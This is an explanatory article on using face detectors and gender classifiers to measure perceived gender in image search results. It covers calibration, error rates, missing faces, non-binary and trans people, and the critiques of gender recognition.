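# Labelling people in image search by gender with face classifiers: calibration, reliability and limits

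## Why people in search images are labelled by gender, and how the labelling works

Gender labelling of search images means recording whether the person in each picture returned by an image search engine looks like a woman or a man. Researchers use the labels to measure how often women appear in the results for a query such as "plumber" or "chief executive", and engineers use them when they want to change how often women appear. People can label images by eye, but software usually labels large collections. One program finds the faces, and a ready-made neural network sorts them into male and female. Both methods record *perceived gender*, the gender a viewer attributes to a person from the image. This may differ from *self-identified gender*, the gender the person says they have. People also disagree about which categories the labels should allow.

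### What the results show and what viewers take from them

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, started with 96 occupations for which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the share of women. In July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 Google Image results for each one. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled every image, and the researchers kept an image only if a majority agreed. They then narrowed the list to 45 occupations by dropping those whose results were unsuitable for counting, such as "hairdresser", which mixed hairdressers with their clients, and "dishwasher", which mostly returned pictures of machines.

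In a study reported by the University of Washington (2015), a model predicted about 45% women in the images for an occupation with equal numbers of women and men (95% confidence interval 38.9% to 48.2%). The study also tested for exaggeration, meaning that a mostly male job would look even more male in the results than it is. A model with exaggeration fitted the data better than one without, but the evidence for this finding is weaker, with p = 0.06 for the comparison. The gap could be much larger for single occupations, as with "CEO", where women made up 11% of the top 100 images and 27% of American chief executives. *An Image of Society* (Metaxa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 2020 data and reported 42% women in the images for a field with 50%, with little improvement since the earlier study.

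Kay and colleagues tested whether image search results change what people believe about occupations. They asked participants what percentage of workers in various occupations were women, hiding the question among others about education, growth and prestige. Two weeks later, they showed the same participants a page of image results for the same occupation, in which they had set the proportion of women, and asked again. The new answers moved slightly towards the proportion in the images, by the "7%" that later work often cites.

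In Kay and colleagues' regression, the percentage of women on the results page has a weight of 0.070, while the participant's own earlier answer has a weight of 0.803. For someone who first said 20%, the fitted equation predicts a second answer of about 24.2% after a page with 10% women and about 27.0% after a page with 50% women, a difference of less than three percentage points. Participants answered immediately after seeing the images, so the experiment did not measure how long the shift lasts. Kay and colleagues suggest that years of exposure might add up, but they did not test this.

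Later experiments mostly found similar effects. *Perceptions in Pixels* (Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports that Metaxa and colleagues replicated the shift, and also found effects on people's interest in an occupation and whether they expected to feel valued in it. Vlasceanu and Amodio used little-known occupations, about which viewers have fewer prior beliefs. According to the Institute for Public Relations, participants in their three studies (of 130, 137 and 128 people) who saw more balanced results chose to hire more women in a hypothetical task. In a further experiment, described in Scimex's *Online images aren't keeping up when it comes to addressing gender bias*, 450 people looked up occupations in either Google Images or Google News, and those who searched for images were more likely to report gender biases.

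There are two reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions here. The first is that occupation queries may be a small part of what people look at. Gleason and colleagues collected 54,070 distinct image queries from a panel of US residents and found that under 5% were open-ended queries about people, with fashion by far the largest group among them. The second is that viewers seem to prefer stereotypical images. When Kay and colleagues asked participants to choose one of eight images for a business presentation and rate the set, participants tended to choose images that matched the usual gender of the job and gave higher ratings to sets that matched it. Balancing the results may therefore lower their perceived quality, at least at first.

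### Why someone has to add the labels

Photographs on the web are not usually labelled with the person's gender. Image collections are also too large for people to label in full, as Celis and Keswani (2019) point out in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*. In *Competent Men and Warm Women*, Otterbacher, Bates and Clough (2017) sent Bing 272 queries about character traits and got back an average of 979 images per query, or roughly 266,000 in total. In a pilot, they had paid people $0.20 for every five images and collected three answers for each. At that rate, labelling the whole collection would have cost about $32,000 before any fees, and they wrote a program instead.

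The labels are used either for measurement or for *re-ranking*. Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018), an example of measurement, used machine vision to label the people in more than 10,000 images for 105 occupations and found that 60% of them were men. Re-ranking changes which results appear, or their order, to meet a target such as equal numbers of women and men. It needs a label for every image before the results appear, whereas measurement needs only a total, which a researcher who knows how often the program errs can correct afterwards.

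### The Occupations dataset

To measure how often a program errs, researchers have to compare its labels with people's. Celis and Keswani's *Occupations dataset* makes this possible for search results. In December 2019 they downloaded the top 100 Google Image results for each of the 96 occupations that Kay and colleagues had used, 9,600 images in all. About 620 Mechanical Turk participants in the United States each labelled the gender and skin tone of the "primary person" in around 50 images. For gender they could answer male, female, "Not applicable" or "Cannot determine". Each image received three answers, and the majority answer became its *human label*, the standard against which researchers score a classifier.

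Celis and Keswani measured agreement between participants with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The average over pairs of participants was 0.58, conventionally a moderate level. This figure covers the whole survey, and the many images with no clear person in them may account for some of the disagreement. For the 2013 images, workers reached a majority on only 64% of the "firefighter" pictures, largely because most of these were dark silhouettes in uniform. Some workers made the mistake of labelling the silhouettes male anyway.

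Mehrotra and Celis (2021), in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, report 3,401 images labelled male, 2,424 labelled female and 3,775 with no gender label. Women are 41.6% of the 5,825 labelled images. Celis and Keswani themselves report 45%, perhaps because they averaged over occupations instead of pooling the images, and they put the 2013 figure at 37%. This looks like more progress than Metaxa and colleagues found, but Celis and Keswani measured only the share of women in the results, while Metaxa and colleagues compared the results with the share of women in each job.

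The 3,775 images without a gender label make up 39% of the dataset. Celis and Keswani offered the two extra answers because some images had several primary persons, some showed people whose features were hidden, and some were cartoons. Pictures with nobody in them are presumably unlabelled too. The three participants may simply have disagreed about other images, since the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes the majority label as one assigned "where possible". Mehrotra and Celis's cross-tabulation of gender and skin-tone labels gives a rough idea of the proportions. Of the 3,775 images, 3,283 have no skin-tone label either, so most of them probably show no single clearly visible person. In the other 492, people could see enough of somebody to judge the skin tone but did not settle on a gender.

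A missing gender label does not mean that the person pictured is non-binary. Any error rate for a gender classifier on this dataset describes at most the 5,825 images on which people could agree, and these are probably the easier ones to classify.

### One image through the process

Mehrotra and Celis ran the Occupations images through a typical chain of programs. Suppose one image is the twelfth result for "plumber" and shows a person in overalls beside a sink.

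The first step is to run a *face detector*, a program that finds faces in an image and returns a box around each. If it finds no face, the image is dropped, even if a human viewer might have judged the person's gender from their clothes. If it finds one, the next step cuts out the face with some of its surroundings. Mehrotra and Celis extended the box by 40% on each side, and where the larger box ran past the edge of the image, they filled the gap by repeating the outermost pixels.

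The crop then goes to a *gender classifier*, a model that takes a face and returns a gender category with a score. Theirs was a convolutional neural network, which slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. Each filter gives a high value wherever the patch beneath it resembles a certain pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. A second layer of filters runs over the output of the first and responds to combinations of those patterns. Many more layers follow in the same way, and the last one produces the score. During training, the network processes many faces with known labels, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the filters so that the scores fit the labels better. The network therefore learns whatever features of the training pictures went along with the labels, which can include hair, make-up or lighting.

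Say the score for our plumber is 0.93 for "man", and so 0.07 for "woman". This is the *confidence score*. It lies between 0 and 1 and looks like a probability, but nothing guarantees that 93% of the faces with this score belong to people whom viewers would call men. *Calibration* is the repair: adjusting scores so that, of the images given probability p of showing a woman, people label a fraction p as women. Mehrotra and Celis divided the range of scores into 20 equal bins and looked up the human labels in each. If the bin from 0.90 to 0.95 held 200 images and people had labelled 170 of them male, every image in that bin would get a probability of 0.85 for "man" and 0.15 for "woman". (The numbers for the plumber are invented; the procedure is theirs.)

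The last step is to use the probabilities. A researcher measuring the results can add 0.15 to the expected number of women on the page. A re-ranking program can look for a set of images whose probabilities add up to the target while keeping the results that the search engine ranked highly. Both could instead use a *hard label*, which keeps only the most likely category and discards the probability, so the plumber would count as a man and add nothing to the number of women.

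### How to count the errors

Celis and Keswani tried one ready-made classifier on the Occupations dataset and reported an error rate of 30%. A single rate like this leaves out which way the errors go, and for a count of women and men that is the important part. The usual vocabulary comes from a table of counts. Here is an invented one for 1,000 images, each with a human label and a hard label from a classifier:

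| | Classifier: woman | Classifier: man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: woman | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| People: man | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of women, or of men, in a set of images. Here it is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%, for women. *Recall* is calculated along a row, as the share of images with a given human label that the classifier labels the same way. It is 320 out of 400, or 80%, for women and 540 out of 600, or 90%, for men. The *false discovery rate* is calculated down a column, as the share of the classifier's labels in a category that are wrong. For women it is 60 out of 380, or about 16%.

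When the base rate changes, a classifier's false discovery rate can change a lot even if its recall stays the same. Suppose the same classifier, with recall of 80% for women and 90% for men, labels 1,000 images of which only 11% show women, as in the 2013 results for "CEO". It correctly labels 88 of the 110 women but also labels 89 of the 890 men as women. Because there are now many more men to misclassify, about half of the images labelled "woman" show men. The hard labels give a figure of 17.7% women, where people see 11%.

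Such lopsided sets are common in search results for occupations. Mehrotra and Celis found that the labelled images were at least 80% men for 29 occupations in the dataset and at least 80% women for 12, so the overall base rate of 41.6% describes few of the pages a user would see.

Real programs can also differ in accuracy between women and men. Otterbacher and colleagues checked theirs, which used general image tags rather than faces, against human labels for the query "person". Its precision (one minus the false discovery rate) was 0.89 for women and 0.95 for men, and its recall was 0.60 for women and 0.67 for men. When it labelled someone a woman it was usually right, but it missed four in ten of the women.

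## Choosing what the label means and which categories it allows

All the error rates so far count disagreements between a program and people who looked at the same images, and nobody asked the people pictured what their gender was. Whether this is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to claim. The choice of categories matters too, because a classifier limited to "male" and "female" will assign one of those labels to every face.

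### Identity, expression and perception

Besides perceived and self-identified gender there is *gender expression*, which is how people present themselves through clothes, hair, make-up and manner. The three agree for most people, but they can differ. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) describes an Instagram user who had tagged a photo as non-binary, a word for people who are not, or not only, men or women. The user wore heavy winged eyeliner in the photo and wrote about the "inner turmoil" of wearing make-up, which people associate with women. Every gender classifier in the study labelled this person female.

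A face crop gives some evidence about gender expression, since it shows make-up, a beard and perhaps some of the hair, but it leaves out posture and most of the clothing. It gives better evidence about perceived gender, because viewers also judge by appearance, though they have more than the face to go on. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reports a finding from sociology that people judge each other's gender by posture, dress and voice, and point to bodily features only afterwards to justify the judgement. In the Occupations dataset, the human labellers saw the whole image while the classifier received a crop around the face, so some of the disagreement between them may come from what the crop left out.

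A face crop gives only indirect evidence of self-identified gender. The evidence is reliable to the extent that people who look like women to others also say they are women, which they usually do. When they don't, a sharper picture or a better network will not help, because the picture does not contain the information.

Perceived gender is the right thing to measure in an audit of what viewers see. When Kay and colleagues showed participants a page of search results, the participants didn't know how the people in the photos identified, so only what they perceived could have shifted their estimates. Such an audit can leave identity aside, as long as it reports its result as the share of people viewers perceive as women.

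A claim about the gender of the people in the pictures needs more evidence than their appearance. Suppose a website for freelancers ranks its members' profile photos, and its owners want to know whether women get fewer of the top places. If the classifier labels a woman male, her place is counted among the men's. To avoid such errors, the owners would have to ask members their gender. For photos from the open web, a caption or a personal profile sometimes gives the person's gender.

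### What a two-way classifier does with everyone else

Scheuerman and colleagues first reviewed the documentation and sample output of ten commercial services that analyse faces or tag images. Eight listed a gender classifier, each with exactly two categories. Seven used "male" and "female" or their initials. The eighth, Clarifai, called its field "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine", which better describes what a face can show. Three of the eight (Baseapp, Face++ and Microsoft) returned a label without a score, so their customers had nothing to calibrate. Some vendors have since withdrawn gender labels.

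Where there is a score, it is tempting to treat values near 0.5 as a third category. The arithmetic shows why this fails. A two-way classifier typically boils a face down to one number, *z*, which is positive if the features point towards "woman" and negative if they point towards "man". It then converts *z* into a score:

score for "woman" = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and score for "man" = 1 − score for "woman"

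When *z* is close to zero, both scores are close to 0.5, either because strong features favour opposite categories or because there are few features to use. An androgynous face, a blurred face and a crop containing two people can all score this way. Clarifai gave a photo of a young woman standing next to a statue 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. It also tagged the image "boy" at 0.91 and "girl" at 0.904. Both tags can score high because each comes from a separate yes-or-no decision, whereas the two gender scores have to add up to 1. The higher gender score is therefore never below 0.5, so a rule that accepts any label with "at least 50% confidence" rejects nothing.

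Non-binary people do not necessarily score near 0.5, because the score depends on how much a face resembles the faces labelled male and female in the training data. One genderqueer user had written that nobody should call them "girl" or "she", but every service labelled them female.

A researcher can still set aside all images with scores between, say, 0.4 and 0.6. This is a reasonable way to avoid guessing, but the images that are hard for the classifier may not be the ones that are unclear to people. A good way to check how far the two groups overlap would be to run the classifier on the 492 images in the Occupations dataset for which people agreed on a skin tone but not on a gender.

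Group photos cause a different problem, because a face classifier labels faces and a search engine returns images. A results page with nine portraits of women and one team photo of nine men is 50% women if counted by person and 90% if counted by image. Both figures are correct, so auditors have to state which one they are using.

### How the services did against people's own descriptions

To test the services, Scheuerman and colleagues needed photos of people who had stated their own gender. They asked seven queer, trans or non-binary contacts for words people use for their gender, and got 24. From these they chose seven that were common as Instagram hashtags and had a fairly clear meaning: #man, #woman, #transman, #transwoman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. They collected 350 photos for each, 2,450 in total. Every photo had to show a single face, at least three-quarters visible,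 without heavy filters or blur, which made the test easier than classifying a page of search results.

They ran the photos through five services, four of which returned a gender (Google's did not). For scoring, they counted "male" as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman. The figures are recall:

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
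|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Scheuerman and colleagues assigned the 0% scores rather than measuring them, because none of the services could return a correct answer for these 1,050 photos. Microsoft's perfect score for #woman is based on 100 photos instead of 350.

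The first two rows may include some trans people, since many trans men simply call themselves men and may have used #man. If some did, the true gap between trans people and cisgender people (those whose gender matches the one assigned to them at birth) is probably a little wider than the table suggests. With 350 photos, a recall of around 70% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so chance could explain the ranking of Clarifai, Microsoft and IBM on trans men, but not the 27-point gap between #man and #transman.

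Scheuerman and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data, but they suspect that it included few trans people and a narrower range of appearances for men than for women. Error rates also differ by skin tone, but their study did not examine this.

These results are less informative for an audit of perceived gender than they seem, because the study compared the services' labels with how people described themselves and did not record what viewers saw in the same photos. When a service labelled a trans man female, viewers might have done the same, or they might have seen a man without hesitation. The second case looks possible, since Microsoft gave the wrong label to a trans man with a beard, and Amazon gave it to one who was shirtless with visible surgical scars. The 29.5% error rate for trans men mixes the two cases in unknown proportions. It is an error rate for self-identified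 gender and should not be applied to perceived gender without collecting viewers' labels for the same kind of photo.

### The case against gender recognition

Keyes read 58 research papers, published between 1995 and 2017, that either developed gender recognition or used it to test a more general method. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having two categories, 72.4% as unchangeable, and 60.3% as a matter of physical features. Most of the others did not discuss the point. Keyes also examined 12 human-computer interaction papers that had used such software, nearly all to study social networks, and found that none mentioned the limits of its categories.

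Some of those papers offered evidence that their labels were reliable. One reported the software's average confidence, 95.22%, but this is only the software's own estimate of how likely its labels were to be right. Another compared the labels with the way Twitter users described themselves, in words such as "mom" or "husband". The labels matched for 82% of 2,433 women and 86% of 2,033 men. Both rates are well below the recall for #woman and #man above, perhaps because a Twitter profile picture can show a child, a celebrity or the back of someone's head.

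Keyes's main argument is that gender recognition starts from a false premise. It assigns people a gender from the outside, but the existence of trans people shows that what a person knows about themselves takes priority over what others assign to them. This argument does not depend on error rates, the features used or the number of trans people in the training data. Keyes concludes that designers should not use gender recognition at all, and that researchers should rely on what people disclose about themselves.

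This argument is convincing if the label is meant to record someone's gender identity. It does not directly apply to an audit of perceived gender, where the label isn't meant to do that. Keyes's second argument does apply. If a study's method can record only two genders, its results will include only two, and the researchers will tend to stop noticing the restriction. The 12 papers are good evidence for this. It is easy to write "perceived" in the methods section and then leave it out of the abstract.

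For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018) interviewed 13 trans people, the group most likely to be mislabelled, by phone about possible uses of gender recognition software in marketing, security and robots. All 13 had serious concerns, and none could think of a benefit for the people being classified. One of the three participants who worked in technology said that the premise was flawed and that adding categories would not help, because nobody can infer gender from appearance with any accuracy.

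Seven of the 13 thought that a wrong label from a machine would be worse than one from a person. Some said they could correct a person but not a machine, and others said a computer's label would seem more objective. Three expected it to feel the same, and three thought it would be less bad because they could dismiss the machine as stupid. The scenarios were hypothetical, the sample was small, and Hamidi and colleagues did not ask about research that publishes only totals. They recommend telling people when software will classify them, letting them opt out, and letting them define their own gender, but they do not call for an end to gender recognition. People in image search results usually do not know that anyone is labelling them, so they cannot opt out or define their own gender.

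Mislabelling trans people has little effect on the overall gender count. Hamidi and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.4 million trans Americans, about six in every thousand adults. If 1,000 people in search results included three trans men and three trans women, then at the average recall figures above, about 0.9 of the men would be labelled women and 0.4 of the women would be labelled men. The measured share of women would rise by about 0.05 percentage points. An audit can therefore measure that share accurately while often mislabelling trans people. Keyes argues that an error rate that falls mainly on one group is discrimination, however small the group. In Scheuerman and colleagues' test, the services gave the wrong label to trans men about twelve times as often as to people who used #man.

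### Do labour statistics require two categories?

A practical reply to these critics is that anyone comparing search results with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' share of women in each occupation needs a figure of the same kind, and additional gender categories would have no counterpart in the Bureau's data.

Kay and colleagues needed to compare image results with official figures to show how far the images for "CEO" understated the share of women. The official figure is based on what people report about themselves and their households, but the image figure is based on what viewers perceive. For most people, the reported and perceived gender are the same, so the comparison works well enough.

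Comparing results requires only that the final figure be defined the same way, as the number of women divided by the number of women and men. The labeller doesn't have to put every image into one of those two groups first. The Occupations dataset had four possible answers, and a share of women can still be calculated from it.

Forcing a choice between two labels can distort the comparison with official figures. Suppose that out of 100 images people see 40 women and 50 men, and cannot tell in the other ten. The share of women among the clear cases is 44.4%. A two-way classifier has to label the ten as women or men, so its result could be anywhere from 40% to 50%. It is unlikely to split them evenly. Some of Kay and colleagues' workers labelled the firefighter silhouettes male, and a classifier that has learned to link helmets or short hair with men could make the same mistake. The need for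 official comparisons therefore justifies two columns in the results table, but not a classifier with only two answers.

Many questions do not involve labour statistics. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, studied how far image models pick up gender associations from their training data. They labelled the data itself, whereas earlier researchers had used the Bureau's figures as a stand-in for it.

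### Four answers and a vote: the LAION-400M labels

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images that developers use to train image models. Girrbach and colleagues ran a detector on it that draws a box around each whole person, whereas most earlier work had used faces. Whole-person boxes keep the clothes and posture that viewers rely on and include people who are facing away, but they are also more likely to contain part of somebody else. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels because, in a test on 1,286 images, automatic labels no longer agreed reliably with human ones below that size. That left just under 200 million boxes.

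Each box could be labelled "male", "female", "mixed" if it contained people of different genders, or "unclear" if it contained no visible person or no clear signs of gender. Three vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text, labelled a sample of three million boxes. They were prompted to name a gender only if they were sure and could point to visual cues. The options appeared in random order in case a model tended to pick the first one.

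All three models gave the same answer for about 73% of the boxes. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.735. Much of the disagreement was about the "unclear" category, because there is no agreed standard for what counts as a sign of gender. One model almost never answered "mixed", so Girrbach and colleagues added a fourth model for that category. For about a quarter of the "mixed" examples, they accepted two votes out of three.

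They then took 25,000 boxes per category, almost all with unanimous votes, and trained a separate classifier on most of them. It was right on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing. This figure overstates its accuracy, because the models had also agreed on the test boxes, and their labels were counted as the correct answers. The classifier matched human labels 95% and 90% of the time in two other datasets, when the only options were male and female.

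In a check with two human annotators on 648 images, the classifier never called someone male whom the annotators called female, or the reverse. The disagreements were all about "mixed" and "unclear". Sometimes the classifier had named a gender for a person who was almost completely hidden, apparently from their clothing. If that pattern holds for search results, the hard part of labelling is deciding when to give no answer, and a test restricted to clear images of men and women will not measure how well a classifier does this.

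The extra categories greatly affect what one can honestly report. About 42% of the boxes were male and 35% female, so women made up 45% of those with a clear label. The other 23%, some 46 million boxes, were mixed or unclear. If a two-way classifier had labelled these as male or female, the overall share of women could have been anywhere from 35% to 58%.

The four categories do not include one for non-binary people. Girrbach and colleagues defend this by arguing that appearance is not enough to identify someone as non-binary, and note that human annotators of FACET, a dataset that offered "nonbinary" as an answer, chose it for under 1% of people. They also accept that leaving the category out contributes to erasing non-binary people from datasets. Hamidi and colleagues' interviewee similarly thought that more categories would not help, but took this as a reason not to build the classifier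 at all, whereas Girrbach and colleagues took it as a reason to use fewer labels and call them "perceived".

| Scheme | Answers | If the image is unclear | If someone is non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial services in 2019 | Male, female | One of the two anyway | One of the two |
| Occupations dataset | Male, female, not applicable, cannot determine | "Cannot determine" | Whatever viewers perceive |
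| LAION-400M labels | Male, female, mixed, unclear | "Unclear" | Whatever the classifier infers from appearance |
| Instagram hashtags | Any word the person chooses | Makes no difference | The person's own word |

Only the hashtags record identity, and only for people who chose to write them. The two middle schemes are the realistic choices for measuring search results.

Another option, which Scheuerman and colleagues suggest, is to label features such as a beard, make-up or a dress instead of gender. This could suit a make-up advertiser who wants to reach people who wear it. It is less useful for an audit of how many people viewers perceive as women, because someone would still have to infer perceived gender from the features.

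### When human labellers disagree

Researchers often call human labels the "ground truth", but the term doesn't suit perceived gender well because people do not always perceive the same thing. The labellers of the Occupations dataset agreed only moderately. On FACET, Girrbach and colleagues tried several models and found that each disagreed with the human labels for 10% to 13% of people. After looking at some of these cases, they attributed the disagreement to mistakes in the labels, and in a few cases the models' answers seemed more plausible to them. They may be right, but agreement between models is weak evidence because models trained on similar images can share the same errors, and the researchers' own checks added only a few more people's perceptions. To settle the question, they would have needed a new group of people to label the same images.

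A majority vote hides this kind of disagreement. Suppose that 70% of all viewers would call the person in a certain image a woman. If three of them label it independently, the chance that at least two say "woman" is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

So the official human label for such an image will be "man" about 22% of the time. A classifier that always gives the most common perception, "woman", will be marked wrong in those cases, and no classifier could do better on images like this. With nine labellers the figure falls to about 10%. Part of any reported error rate is therefore noise from the small number of votes, and this noise will be largest for ambiguous images.

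Recording the share of votes is more useful than recording only the majority label. If two of three labellers choose "woman", the image can be recorded as 0.67, which keeps an ambiguous image distinct from one on which everybody agreed. The Occupations labellers were all in the United States, and viewers elsewhere may read hair, clothes or jewellery differently, so an audit of what people in India see when they search for "nurse" should use labellers from India.

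Girrbach and colleagues warn that automatic labelling can apply the habits of a particular group of viewers to millions of images and make those habits look like objective facts. The effect would be strongest with a classifier that matched its human labels perfectly.

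## Finding the faces and accounting for the people missed

A gender classifier's label for an image can be compared with a human label only if the classifier receives a face. Mehrotra and Celis ran a face detector over the 5,825 images labelled male or female in the Occupations dataset and found a face in 4,494, or 77%. They dropped the other 1,331, so their image search results use at most 47% of the original 9,600 images. *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2022) prepared the dataset in the same way and kept the same number of images, so any bias from the missing ones probably affects both papers.

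### What a detector returns, and the settings around it

Google's *Face Detection*, a page about one of the company's detectors, lists a typical output for each face: the coordinates of a box, up to 34 landmarks such as the eyes and mouth, three angles for the position of the head, and a confidence score. The score is an estimate of how likely the box is to contain a face, and is unrelated to gender.

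Detectors usually propose many boxes, and the program discards those with a confidence below a threshold set by the user. Mehrotra and Celis based their code on PyImageSearch's *face detection with opencv and deep learning* (2018), a tutorial whose program keeps only detections above a minimum confidence. DeepStack's *Face Detection*, the manual for another detector, gives a default of 0.45 and an example that lowers it to 0.30. A lower threshold catches more blurred and half-hidden faces, but it also mistakes more logos and door handles for faces. The same threshold isn't equivalent across programs. Running the images at two thresholds is an easy way to check whether the share of women changes.

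Image size also affects which faces a detector finds. Mehrotra and Celis's detector works on images of 300 by 300 pixels. If a face is 80 pixels wide in a photo 1,200 pixels wide, shrinking the photo to that size leaves the face only 20 pixels wide. Other detectors may work better on small faces. DeepFace, an open-source Python package for analysing faces, offers about 20 detectors and uses OpenCV by default. Its developers recommend RetinaFace or MTCNN when accuracy matters more than speed. These are slower, but usually fast enough for an audit of a few thousand images.

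The crop margin determines how much of the area around a face is passed to the classifier. Widening a box by 40% on each side makes it 1.8 times as wide and as high, so the original box fills only about 31% of the crop. The rest is hair, neck, collar and background. Viewers also use some of this, but a wide margin can include half of a neighbour's face. DeepFace adds no margin by default. The safest margin is the one used in the classifier's training pictures, because a different one can change the labels for the same photos.

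When an image contains several faces, the researcher needs a rule for choosing one, because the human label in the Occupations dataset describes the "primary person". The program could take the largest box, the most central one or the one with the highest score. Each rule sometimes fails. For example, in a photo of a nurse bending over a patient, the patient's face may be the largest. Dropping every image with several faces avoids this mistake, but it probably removes more images of teachers and nurses than of novelists.

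Detectors also mistake other things for faces. Mehrotra and Celis did not check for this, and they note that it introduces some error, as it would in practice. If the detector mistakes the badge on a masked firefighter's helmet for a face, the image counts among the 4,494 and the classifier assigns a gender to the badge. The share of images with a correctly found face may therefore be below 77%.

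### Why the missing people are not a random sample

Losing 23% of the images would do little harm if the losses were random, but they probably depend on occupation. Google says its detector may miss faces whose pupils are less than ten pixels apart, heads turned away from the camera, and faces that are blurred, badly lit or partly covered. Welders, for example, wear masks, farmers appear as small figures in a field, and mechanics look down at an engine.

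Studies of AI-generated pictures show roughly how much the loss can vary. For *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), researchers generated 200 images of astronauts, but most showed a faceless figure in a helmet and only 93 were usable. The other occupations they describe had no such losses, except that one model drew buildings when asked for an architect. In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), hats and helmets hid the faces of some gardeners and firefighters, and other workers had their backs to the viewer. The researchers generated 176 extra images across eleven occupations. Photographs may differ from generated pictures, but the firefighter silhouettes in Kay and colleagues' search results caused the same difficulty.

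If most of the people whose faces are hidden by helmets are men, women will be overrepresented among the faces that remain. Surgical masks on nurses and dental hygienists would have the opposite effect. The total number of missed faces doesn't show which effect is larger.

Gender bias in the face detector seems to be a smaller problem than pictures with no usable face, which can distort the results far more. Google reports that recall, here the share of visible faces the detector finds, differs by less than 3% between groups by perceived gender. If 40% of the faces are women's, and the detector finds 93% of the men's faces and 90% of the women's, women make up 39.2% of the faces found, less than one percentage point below their true share.

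### Face size on four search engines

Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Representativeness and face-ism*, measured how prominent women's and men's faces are in search results. In March 2021 they had 240 automated browsers send six queries, such as "person" and "intelligent woman", to Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex, and collected the first 100 images each time. Of the 30,043 images, 17.14% had no face and 14.08% had several. The researchers excluded both groups, about three in ten images.

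They used Amazon's Rekognition service, which returns up to 100 faces per image, starting with the largest, according to AWS's *detect-faces* page. A research assistant checked the results by eye and found that Rekognition had detected a face in 98.3% of the images that contained one. Only eight of the 3,237 images it tagged as having a face had none. So most of the 17% did not show a face.

The 23% of images lost in Mehrotra and Celis's study differ from the other losses because people had recognised a man or a woman in all of them, perhaps from clothes or posture. Some of the faces were hidden, and the detector overlooked others. A better detector can recover only the overlooked faces.

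For each remaining image, Ulloa and colleagues divided the height of the head by the height of the visible body. The result is close to 1 for a tight portrait and much lower for a full-length picture. Earlier research on magazines, art and profile photos had typically found higher values for men, a pattern known as *face-ism*. The table gives the average for women minus the average for men, so a negative number means that women's faces were less prominent:

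| Query | Google | Bing | Baidu | Yandex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "person" | −0.064 | −0.027* | −0.173 | +0.080 |
| "intelligent person" | −0.202 | −0.043 | +0.053* | +0.014* |
| "woman" and "man" | −0.026 | −0.077 | −0.028* | +0.049 |
| "intelligent woman" and "intelligent man" | +0.003* | −0.107 | +0.042* | +0.026 |

\* No statistically significant difference.

Women's faces were less prominent in seven of the 16 comparisons and more prominent in three, all of them on Yandex.

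For portraits, these gaps should hardly affect detection. If a person fills the height of a 300-pixel picture, ratios of 0.4 and 0.6 give faces 120 and 180 pixels high, both of which are large. The gap matters more for distant figures. If the person takes up only a third of the picture's height, ratios of 0.15 and 0.25 give faces of 15 and 25 pixels, and a detector might miss the smaller one. Google's detector may also miss faces that fill more than 90% of the image's height or width, so it could miss some men on engines that show them in close-up.

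Ulloa and colleagues could calculate the ratio only where Rekognition had found both a face and a body, so anyone whose face was too small to find is missing from the table. Their queries were also about people in general, not occupations. The results are a good reason to check detection losses separately for each engine, but an auditor can't use them to predict which gender the detector will miss more often.

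### How far the missing images could move the result

Without any assumption about the missing people, it is still possible to say how wrong the result could be. Let *f* be the share of images in which the detector found a face, and *p* the share of women among those. The overall share of women is lowest if every missed image shows a man and highest if every one shows a woman:

lowest share = *f* × *p*

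highest share = *f* × *p* + (1 − *f*)

If 40% of the 4,494 detected faces were women's (about 1,798) and all of their labels were correct, the share of women among all 5,825 images would be between 31% and 54%. The lower figure assumes that none of the 1,331 missed images showed women (1,798 / 5,825), and the upper figure assumes that all of them did ((1,798 + 1,331) / 5,825). The range is 23 percentage points wide because the detector missed 23% of the images, and collecting more images with the same miss rate would not narrow it.

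For a single occupation the range can be much wider. If people see a man or a woman in 60 images of firefighters, and the detector finds 30 faces, three of them women's, the measured share of women is 10%, but the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 55%.

The ends of the range are unlikely, since hardly anyone would expect all the missed firefighters to be women. But an auditor who reports 40% without mentioning the missed images is also assuming that they contain the same share of women as the rest. This can be checked in the Occupations dataset, where human labels cover the missed images too and put the overall share of women at 41.6%. If the assumed 40% is right for the images where a face was found, about 626 of the 1,331 missed images, or 47%, would show women. Anyone with the dataset could get the real figure by sorting the missed images by their human labels.

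Recording the share of women as zero for a query with no detected faces would be riskier, because it would make a job whose workers all wear masks look like a job with no women.

### Narrowing the range

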